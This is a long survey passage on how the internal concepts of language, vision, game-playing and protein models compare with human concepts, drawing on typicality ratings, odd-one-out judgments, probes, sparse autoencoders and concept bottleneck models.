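*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal representations of more than 40 language models with human ratings from three classic psychology studies from the 1970s. In those studies, people rated how typical items such as "robin" or "penguin" are of a category such as "bird". The studies cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

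The first test compared the boundaries between categories. An algorithm grouped items with similar activations into as many clusters as there were human categories. The score is 1 if the clusters match the human categories perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance. The models scored about 0.55 in their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, doing as well as or better than models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, did about as well as recent models. Much of the way people divide things into categories therefore seems recoverable from which words occur together.

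The models did much worse at matching human judgments of typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model with the human concept should represent "robin" in a direction closer to that of "bird" than it does "penguin". Shani and colleagues ranked the members of each category by this angle and compared the results with human typicality rankings. Most correlations were below 0.2, although BERT reached 0.38. The correlations were especially low in the layers that separated the categories best.

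Shani and colleagues attribute the difference to a trade-off between compression and meaning. They score a way of grouping items by

L = complexity + β × spread

Complexity is how far knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is, measured in bits. For n items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂, …, it equals log₂ n − (1/n) Σ nᵢ log₂ nᵢ. Spread is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Its weight in the score, β, is set to 1. Lower scores are better.

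Suppose a model places four animals along a line, roughly by how well they fly, with the robin at 0, the bat at 1, the penguin at 4 and the mouse at 5.

| Grouping | Complexity | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (robin, penguin) and mammals (bat, mouse) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Fliers (robin, bat) and the rest (penguin, mouse) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The clusters from every model scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient but richer concepts. But the comparison favours the models, because it measures distances in their own space and the clustering algorithm looks for the groups with the least spread there. In the example, birds and mammals score worse because the line tracks flight, so their score doesn't measure how efficiently people store the two categories.

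### Other ways to read out typicality

Shani and colleagues needed access to the models' internal numbers, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the test with sparse autoencoders, mainly on a small version of Google's Gemma 3. They measured the similarity of two words by the overlap between the features each one activated. In most categories the correlation with human typicality was close to zero, and the features recovered category boundaries no better than the raw activations did. Adding an adjective to a noun also unexpectedly switched off some of the features that had been active for the noun alone, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel.

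Models match human judgments much better when researchers ask them directly. In *Uncovering the semantics of concepts using GPT-4*, GPT-4 rated how typical books were of their genres and how typical tweets by members of the US Congress were of their parties. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at least as strongly as the best earlier computer measure did. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of everyday categories also match human norms closely in English and French.

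These models evidently contain usable information about typicality. The weak correlations show only that the angle between two words' vectors is a poor measure of it. The angle between "penguin" and "bird", for example, reflects every way the two are related, not just how typical a penguin is as a bird.

### Likely, unlikely, impossible and nonsensical events

Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, searched for directions in a model's activations that match human distinctions between kinds of event. Their sentences described events that were probable (chilling a drink with ice), improbable (with snow), impossible (with fire) or inconceivable (with "yesterday"). To compare two kinds, they took pairs of sentences that differed in little else, subtracted one sentence's activations from the other's and averaged the differences. The resulting direction should identify which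 sentence in a new pair is, for example, the impossible one.

In models with 2 billion or more parameters, these directions worked at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* reports that they were roughly 85% accurate even at telling improbable events from impossible ones, where guessing would give 50%. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) found that output probabilities do not reliably separate those two kinds. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones even though they rated both as equally unlikely, at almost zero. The models' direction between impossible and inconceivable events correlated mostly with how easily people could imagine the scene.

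Lepori and colleagues also tested whether the directions predict where people disagree. They fitted a simple formula to people's answers for all but one of the sentences, then used it to predict the answers for the remaining one. The table shows some examples, with predictions from Gemma-2-9B.

| "Someone is about to ..." | People who called it possible | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
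|---|---|---|---|
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The activations order these events much as people do, including the borderline case. But the formula's boundary comes from human answers, so the model's own boundary might be somewhere else.

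### The odd-one-out task

Both kinds of study described so far began with categories that researchers had chosen. In the odd-one-out task, researchers instead infer the important properties from people's choices. A participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, so the third object provides the context for comparing any pair. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that, given a tomato, milk and a table, people might pair the tomato with the milk because both are food, but if wine replaces the table, they might pair the milk with the wine.

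The dataset covers 1,854 everyday objects, which can form over a billion triplets. About 12,000 people judged 4.7 million of them. To find the dimensions behind these choices, researchers give each object a list of non-negative weights. As in the study of 162 vision models, the products of two objects' weights add up to their similarity, sᵢⱼ. The probability that people pair objects i and j, leaving k as the odd one out, is

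exp(sᵢⱼ) / [exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ)]

Suppose the dimensions are "food" and "drink", and the weights are (2, 0) for a tomato, (1, 2) for milk and for wine, and (0, 0) for a table. Among the tomato, the milk and the table, the tomato and the milk have a similarity of 2 and the other pairs have a similarity of 0, so people should pair the tomato with the milk 79% of the time. If wine replaces the table, the milk and the wine have a similarity of 5, and people should pair the tomato with the milk only 5% of the time.

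Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty for using many dimensions, so only a few dozen remain. The 66 dimensions fitted to people's choices correctly predict 64.1% of new choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The best possible accuracy is about 67%, because people disagree, and predicting the most popular answer to every triplet would still be wrong about a third of the time.

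### Where language models match people

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave two models the same 4.7 million triplets. ChatGPT-3.5 read the objects' names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs. Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the number for people. Most had an obvious label, such as "animal-related" or "food-related". Thirty-one of ChatGPT's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. This is a generous standard, since two dimensions with a correlation of 0.4 share only 16% of their variation.

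Some mismatches were in how finely the models divided things. ChatGPT had separate dimensions for fruit and vegetables, and for wild animals and livestock, where people had broader ones. Gemini merged the human dimensions "animal-related" and "disgusting" into one for insects. People also had dimensions for red, white and black, but neither model had one for a specific colour. For ChatGPT, this may be partly because it was given general descriptions of objects, which don't mention the colour of the one in the photograph. Gemini was given the photographs, so this doesn't explain why it lacked them.

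*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap across about 4,400 words. Models trained only on text resembled people on features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not on those that do.

A model's concept may be easier to find when the context makes clear which concept is meant. In *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed Meta's LLaMA3-70B examples of definitions paired with words, then gave it a new definition and asked for the word. With 24 examples, it produced exactly the right word 89% of the time. The researchers used its activations just before the answer as its representation of the concept. These activations predicted people's odd-one-out choices 63.2% of the time, compared with 48.1% for fixed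 word representations and a ceiling of 67.7%. The activations' score was 87% of the way from guessing to the ceiling, even though the people had seen pictures and the model had read only definitions. The activations also put 92% of objects in the right broad category. A later version of the study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), notes that the model still differed from people on visual properties.

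Newer and more capable models don't always match people's concepts more closely. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used 35,000 answers from each model to build a 30-dimensional map of 128 objects, then measured how well it fitted the human map. Larger models generally fitted better, but the strongest predictor of fit was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Several open models beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4, despite much lower scores on a standard reasoning test. FastText, which gives each word one fixed representation, also did notably well. Because the maps came from the models' answers, instruction training may have made the models better at handling the question without changing their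 concepts.

### Vision networks and appearance

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied the odd-one-out method to VGG-16, an image-recognition network. They used its activations to calculate which photograph it would treat as the odd one out in each of 20 million triplets. This gave 70 dimensions, compared with 68 from the human choices.

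Two experts then judged whether each dimension was mainly about meaning, mainly about appearance or a mixture. Meaning clearly dominated the human dimensions. Appearance and mixed dimensions made up a much larger share in VGG-16 and four other networks. One of the four, CLIP, which learned from images with captions, leaned less towards appearance than VGG-16, so learning from captions may reduce the difference without removing it.

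Overall, the human and VGG-16 similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but even similar dimensions could cover different things. For example, a VGG-16 dimension that seemed to stand for animals was very low for some photographs of animals and high for some photographs of cages and mesh.

### Training models towards human judgments

If ordinary training leaves these gaps, human data might close them. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) first adjusted one large vision model to fit the human odd-one-out choices. It reached 61.7% accuracy, against a ceiling of 66.7%. They then used this model to label a huge number of new triplets, and trained other vision models to reproduce its labels.

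The results were tested with new human choices on three kinds of triplets: some mixed broadly different things, some came from within one category, and some tested the boundary of a category. The table gives the approximate range of scores across models.

| Triplets | Agreement among people | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Within one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
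| Category boundary | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

The largest gains were on broad distinctions. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar colours and textures, but after the training it placed them near other animals. The models' uncertainty also became more human. On broad distinctions, its correlation with how long people took to answer rose from almost zero to about 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as the better vision models had done before this training, or slightly better.

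The models' practical performance improved too. With only one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. The models also did better on kinds of image missing from their training data, and gained up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs chosen to fool image-recognition systems. This suggests that the human way of dividing up pictures is useful for more than imitating people. But people defined the categories in these tests, so a system with other tasks might gain less. Standard training on millions of images also hadn't produced this structure by itself, which counts against a strong form of the convergence view.

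### The gap between models and people, and between people

After training, the models matched people's choices on broad distinctions more often than people matched each other. The models were scored on how often they matched the majority's answer, so they could outscore a typical person without being more human. For example, if 60% of people choose the same object in every triplet, a model that always chooses that object gets a perfect score, while a typical person gets 60%.

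The ceiling counts disagreement between people as noise, but some of it reflects real differences in their concepts. When Marti and colleagues asked people about animals and politicians, for example, people repeated their own answers far more often than they agreed with each other. Those comparisons differed from the odd-one-out task, so the figures don't carry over directly. But if the odd-one-out data are similar, most of the disagreement is between people who would each give the same answer again.

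A model that fits the pooled answers might therefore not match any individual. Suppose half of a group compares objects by use and the other half by colour. The pooled similarities weigh use and colour equally, and a model that did the same would fit them perfectly, although nobody in the group compares objects that way. Conversely, a model four or five points below the ceiling might be no further from the average than many individuals are. To settle this, researchers would need to score each person as well as the model.

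*Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings of sentences by people and models. The models' ratings agreed fairly well with people's. The paper also compared which sentences each treated as alike, and on this measure models agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

### The same choice for different reasons

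Each odd-one-out choice shows only which pair the observer found most similar, so different concepts can lead to the same choice. Given a lion, a tiger and a bus, one observer might pair the lion with the tiger because both are animals, and another because both are tawny. Their choices would differ only on a triplet such as a lion, a polar bear and a sand dune, where the first observer would still pair the animals and the second would pair the lion with the dune. Lions and tigers share so many properties that most triplets containing both can't show which concept an observer used.

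Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time to find which mattered most for each choice. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and VGG-16 chose the same object for different reasons. People relied mostly on meaning, while the network relied more on appearance. Du and colleagues found that people and ChatGPT sometimes disagreed because they relied on different dimensions. For example, people chose by redness and ChatGPT by whether the objects were protective.

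Differences between a model's concepts and people's are easier to detect with several tasks. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared the structures that emerge from listing an object's features, judging similarity among three objects, and rating the similarity of pairs. People's three structures largely agreed. The structure from GPT-3's triplet judgments closely matched the human one, accounting for 80% of its variation, but GPT-3's structures were less consistent across tasks than people's. Newer models may be more consistent.

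Examining a model's dimensions one at a time can also miss how they differ from human concepts. Before comparing VGG-16 with people, Mahner and colleagues examined its dimensions with standard interpretability tools. Heat maps showed that the dimensions responded to the relevant parts of pictures, and images generated to maximise a dimension fitted its label. Only the direct comparison with people revealed that a detector based on the "animal" dimension would miss some animals and pick out some cages.

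## What models learn where people have few concepts or different ones

Much of the similarity between models and people could come from the human text, pictures and labels that the models were trained on. Board games, arithmetic, planetary orbits and biological sequences allow a better test, because the training data contain moves, numbers or molecules and few human descriptions of them. If networks trained on such data still develop human concepts, the structure of the task is a more likely explanation than human descriptions. If they develop other concepts, it matters whether people can learn them.

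### Othello and the wrong pair of colours

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares. The lists don't include colours, flips or a board. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When the researchers excluded all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

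To test whether the network represented the state of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. A more powerful probe, itself a small network, was wrong only 1.7% of the time. Li and colleagues inferred that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

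In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) changed only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" from the current player's point of view. Their linear probes were then right more than 99% of the time.

The first labels, black and white, failed for the same reason that a linear probe can't find the colour of the cubes and spheres in a network that stores shape and "oddness". The direction for "mine" corresponds to black on Black's turns and white on White's, so over a whole game it gives no information about colour. The probe can still find the empty squares, which made up about 53% of all squares. If it found all of them and guessed the colour of the rest, it would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probes for black and white scored about 75%.

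The network also uses these directions. Nanda and colleagues pushed the activations for one disc from "yours" to "mine" or back, and the network's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the push.

The rules are the same for both players, so a network that represents pieces as "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same representation even in a single-layer network, and *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports that linear probes for chess-playing language models also work for "mine" and "yours" but not for white and black. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts to look for structure that separate probes for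 each square miss. It finds that the directions for different squares share structure, as one would expect if the network reuses "mine" on every square.

The concept was already familiar to people, so the case mildly favours convergence. However, people invented the game, and under its rules any good predictor has to track the discs.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's activations. This is better evidence that AI systems converge on human concepts than similar results from language models, because AlphaZero's training included no human games.

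Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and others it rated clearly lower, and searched for a direction v in its activations that separates them at every step t:

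v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ are the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ those along a worse one. For plans that avoid something, the method reverses the inequality. Among the directions that satisfy these conditions, it favours those that use few neurons.

To avoid simple ideas, Schut and colleagues used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the resulting directions twice. The first filter kept only concepts that another network could learn. For each concept, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplify the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

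The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

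Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles for three or four concepts each. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
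| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. The advanced pawn weakens the opponent's king just enough that, in one line of play, White can give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a lasting advantage. Players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination was new to the grandmaster. After studying this concept, the grandmaster went from 0 to 2 correct answers out of 4.

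*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the earlier version of the study, describes a concept the grandmasters didn't learn. It involves gaining space while a pawn behind, sometimes at the expense of the king's safety. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the training but rejected its move in a similar puzzle afterwards, because the opponent could try to keep the extra pawn. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero has many of the same concepts as people but prioritizes them differently.

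The results are encouraging, but the sample is tiny. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general. They compared training the student network on a concept with training it on random AlphaZero positions, but they didn't give the random positions to any grandmasters. They also can't state exactly what the puzzles for one concept have in common.

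These AlphaZero concepts are the best example so far of concepts that are new but teachable, as Wentworth expects most unfamiliar ones to be. But Schut and colleagues selected them for being teachable, so these examples don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. They expect many of the rejected candidates to be known ideas or to apply to only one position, so those candidates aren't necessarily alien.

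Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, see more reason to expect alien concepts. They studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. Probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, were up to 85% accurate in early layers but only 50–65% accurate by layer 15 of 18. The later layers may use concepts that people don't have, but the fall in accuracy doesn't establish this. Those layers may instead discard information that earlier layers have already used to choose a move. The early layers are also close to the raw description of the board, so the probes there may have computed some of the concepts themselves rather than found them in the model.

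Some recent work tries to put such concepts into words. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) scores an explanation of a chess move by how well its ideas apply to new positions. Language models did poorly when asked directly, but their average score nearly tripled when they first looked for properties that appear after one move but not after another. People can also learn from machines without such explanations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how human Go players improved by adopting unconventional ideas from AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind system.

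### Adding numbers around a clock

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 5 = 2. People add with digits and carry. Small networks trained on modular addition do something quite different, which *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the clock algorithm. If the numbers wrap around at p, the network represents each number a as a point on a circle:

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

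The whole number k is a frequency, the number of times the points go around the circle as a runs from 0 to p.

Take p = 12 and k = 1, so that each hour is 30 degrees. The number 9 is at 270 degrees, or (0, −1), and 5 is at 150 degrees, or (−0.87, 0.5). The network has these coordinates rather than the angles, but it can combine them with two standard identities:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

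sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes the last step. For each candidate answer c, the network turns the result back by c's angle, which gives the score cos(w(a + b − c)). The correct answer, 2 o'clock, scores 1, but 1 o'clock and 3 o'clock both score 0.87. If the numbers wrapped around at 113 instead of 12, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from several frequencies. The table shows how a second frequency, k = 5, helps on the 12-hour clock.

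| Candidate answer | Score from k = 1 | Score from k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that real networks use three to eight frequencies, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the result as a majority vote among them.

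Some networks use another method, the "pizza" algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7 o'clock, and twice 7 is 14, which is 2 o'clock again. When the two points are nearly opposite, the midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read, so the network needs other frequencies. A single network can use both the clock and the pizza algorithms.

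*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examines whether the choice between the clock and pizza methods also depends on the learning rule, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It scores networks trained with several rules on a scale where an earlier clock network had 0.85 and a pizza network 0.17. All of them scored between 0.976 and 0.990, although one rule made the network rely on more frequencies than usual.

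The clock algorithm is a new way of adding, but anyone who knows trigonometry can learn it. It partly supports both views. Digits and carrying suit people who write numbers down, and the networks work without them. The circle reflects the structure of the task, and both clock and pizza networks use it. They compute with it differently, so networks can have similar internal states even when their mechanisms differ.

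### Orbits without Newton's law

The astronomer Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits would make the same step from Kepler to Newton. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

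The test for Newton's law was an inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in some ways rather than others when it has little data. The probe is based on the idea that a network with a particular world model should rely on it when learning something new.

One of their simpler worlds shows how the probe works. An agent moves along a row of five squares, and the network receives only its moves (left, right or stay). From the first square, "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both lead to square 3. The researchers give each square a random label of 0 or 1, train the network briefly on 100 labelled sequences and record its predictions for new ones. They repeat this with 100 random labellings, starting from the original network each time. If the network represents sequences by the square they end on, it should always give the same prediction for two sequences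 that end on the same square, and often give different predictions for sequences that end on different squares. A transformer scored 0.48 on the first test and 0.68 on the second, and an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

For the orbits, the labels depended on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together determine what happens next under Newton's laws. The network's answers were often similar for very different physical states and different for similar ones. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the force, then searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Each of five samples of solar systems gave a different, nonsensical formula. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true physical state recovered Newton's law in all five.

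On the same kind of inductive-bias probe for Othello, a trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one. It tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. A network can represent the board without relying on it for every new task, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the success of the linear probes. Training on Othello also helped with some tasks about the board. In predicting which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. A low score on the inductive-bias probe therefore isn't enough to show that a network lacks the concept.

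In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated starting representation, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly, which made it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

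Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could see. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999 for force.

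The second result has a simple explanation. If a planet was at 10 and then at 9 along some axis, it would be at 8 next if no force acted on it. Any difference from 8 is due to gravity, so a network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the force to predict the next one. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, and in these noisy predictions the ellipse was more accurate.

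The network that was given more of the past had therefore learned a familiar concept, Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's force. As with Othello, researchers who looked only for the concept they expected could have concluded that the network had no good model of its world. The result also supports the view that concepts depend on an observer's circumstances, because changing how much of the past a network was given changed which concepts it formed. However, Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so it is unclear whether their networks would use force or ellipses to learn new tasks. The original network is still harder to understand, because nobody has found a simple description of what it learned.

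### Proteins and genomes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids. People choose which proteins to sequence, but the sequences come from evolution and contain no human descriptions. To see what the models learn, researchers train sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and compare the resulting features with Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked things like binding sites.

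*InterPLM* (2024) tested 433 of these biological concepts. As many as 2,548 features in a single layer strongly matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. In randomised models, hundreds of features responded to single amino acids, but none matched a biological concept. The matches in the trained model therefore came from training, unlike many well-explained features of language models, which also appear in untrained networks.

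Larger models seem to cover more human concepts. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), features from a model with 3 billion parameters matched 48.9% of 476 known concepts, compared with 15–20% for a model with 8 million. This is some of the clearest evidence that models converge on human concepts, because the larger model was not trained on more human text.

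But most features don't match anything in the database. *RumiFold* (2026) found matches for 21.3% of the features from the protein model ESM-C. RumiFold itself, a language model that also predicts how proteins fold, had matches for 13.7% of its features after training on biologists' terms for protein functions, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied models of gene activity in single cells and linked 52.4% of one model's 82,525 features to at least one known group of genes. This is a looser standard than matching a particular site in a protein, so the figures aren't comparable. The paper also found little sign that the features capture which genes control which others.

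An unmatched feature could represent something biologists don't know, but there are more ordinary explanations. One is that biologists' records are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that the main database of short functional patterns in proteins contained only about 350 as of 2025. One group of features in *InterPLM* had no label in Swiss-Prot, but the researchers recognised by hand that it responded to glycosyltransferases, a known family of enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. *RumiFold* counts a missing annotation as a failure to match, so its match percentages are lower limits. A feature can also be too specific to match a broad label, or can come from the autoencoder rather than the protein model.

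A language model can also describe the features. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses GPT-5's descriptions of all 16,384 features from an autoencoder for ESM-C. Describing a feature is much easier than matching it to a known concept, so these descriptions don't show that biologists already have all of these concepts.

Results are similar for other biological molecules. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes earlier work in which features from Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, marked stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. The model learned this familiar concept without labels. *SAE-RNA* (2025) links features from an RNA model to known structures, but warns that this doesn't yet establish any of the features as new biological concepts.

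*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of small antibody fragments called nanobodies, comes closer to a discovery. The model's features linked to heat resistance responded to known stabilising factors, such as certain chemical bonds, and also to amino acids that nobody had identified as stabilising. These amino acids are only candidates until someone replaces them in the laboratory and measures whether the nanobody becomes less stable. If it does, biologists will have learned a new fact from the model, though one that fits their existing concept of stability.

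## What happens when a model is required to use human concepts

Researchers can also build a model that has to base every decision on human concepts chosen in advance, whereas nobody told the networks trained on board games, orbits and proteins which concepts to use. Requiring specific concepts is much stricter than training a model towards human similarity judgments, which changes a representation without limiting what it contains. If the restricted model does as well as an unrestricted one, the chosen concepts may be enough for the task, but if it does worse, they may leave out something useful.

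### Two stages with named concepts in between

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a model into two functions:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The first function, g, turns an input x, such as a photograph of a bird, into a list of scores for named concepts. The second, f, turns those scores into an answer ŷ, such as the bird's species, without access to the photograph. The bird data contain 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colours and beak shapes.

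Suppose f has to tell a cardinal from a summer tanager. The males of both species are red, but only the cardinal has a tall crest. A simple f might use these totals:

cardinal = red + 2 × crest

tanager = red + 1

In one photograph, leaves cover part of the bird's head, and g gives "red" a score of 1 and "crest" a score of 0.2. The cardinal's total is 1.4 and the tanager's is 2, so the model predicts "tanager". If a person who can make out the crest changes its score to 1, the cardinal's total rises to 3 and the prediction changes to "cardinal" without retraining.

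Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the true labels. In one task, the model graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and joint narrowing. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

They trained the two functions in different ways. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In joint training, f and g learn together by minimising

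error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts

where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

| Model | Species identified correctly | Typical error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, trained independently | 76.0% | 0.435 |
| Bottleneck, trained jointly | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | 82.5% | 0.441 |

The jointly trained bird model recovered most of the lost accuracy. But joint training also lets the answers influence the concept scores, so a score can contain information beyond the concept it is named after.

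### How a score can carry extra information

Researchers call this extra information "leakage". In the world of cubes and spheres, suppose a model has to name both the shape and the colour of an object, but its bottleneck contains only the concept "blue". If g could output only whether the object is blue, f would have to guess the shape and would be right half the time. But g can output any number between 0 and 1, and training g and f together could produce the scores below. f then picks the kind of object whose usual score is closest to g's output.

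| Object | Score for "blue" | Answer | True value of "blue" | Answer after correcting the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.1 | Red cube | 0 | Red cube |
| Red sphere | 0.3 | Red sphere | 0 | Red cube |
| Blue cube | 0.7 | Blue cube | 1 | Blue sphere |
| Blue sphere | 0.9 | Blue sphere | 1 | Blue sphere |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model's concept accuracy is 100%. Its answers are also 100% correct, because the scores encode shape as well as colour. Replacing each score with the true colour value removes the information about shape, and the accuracy of the answers falls to 50%.

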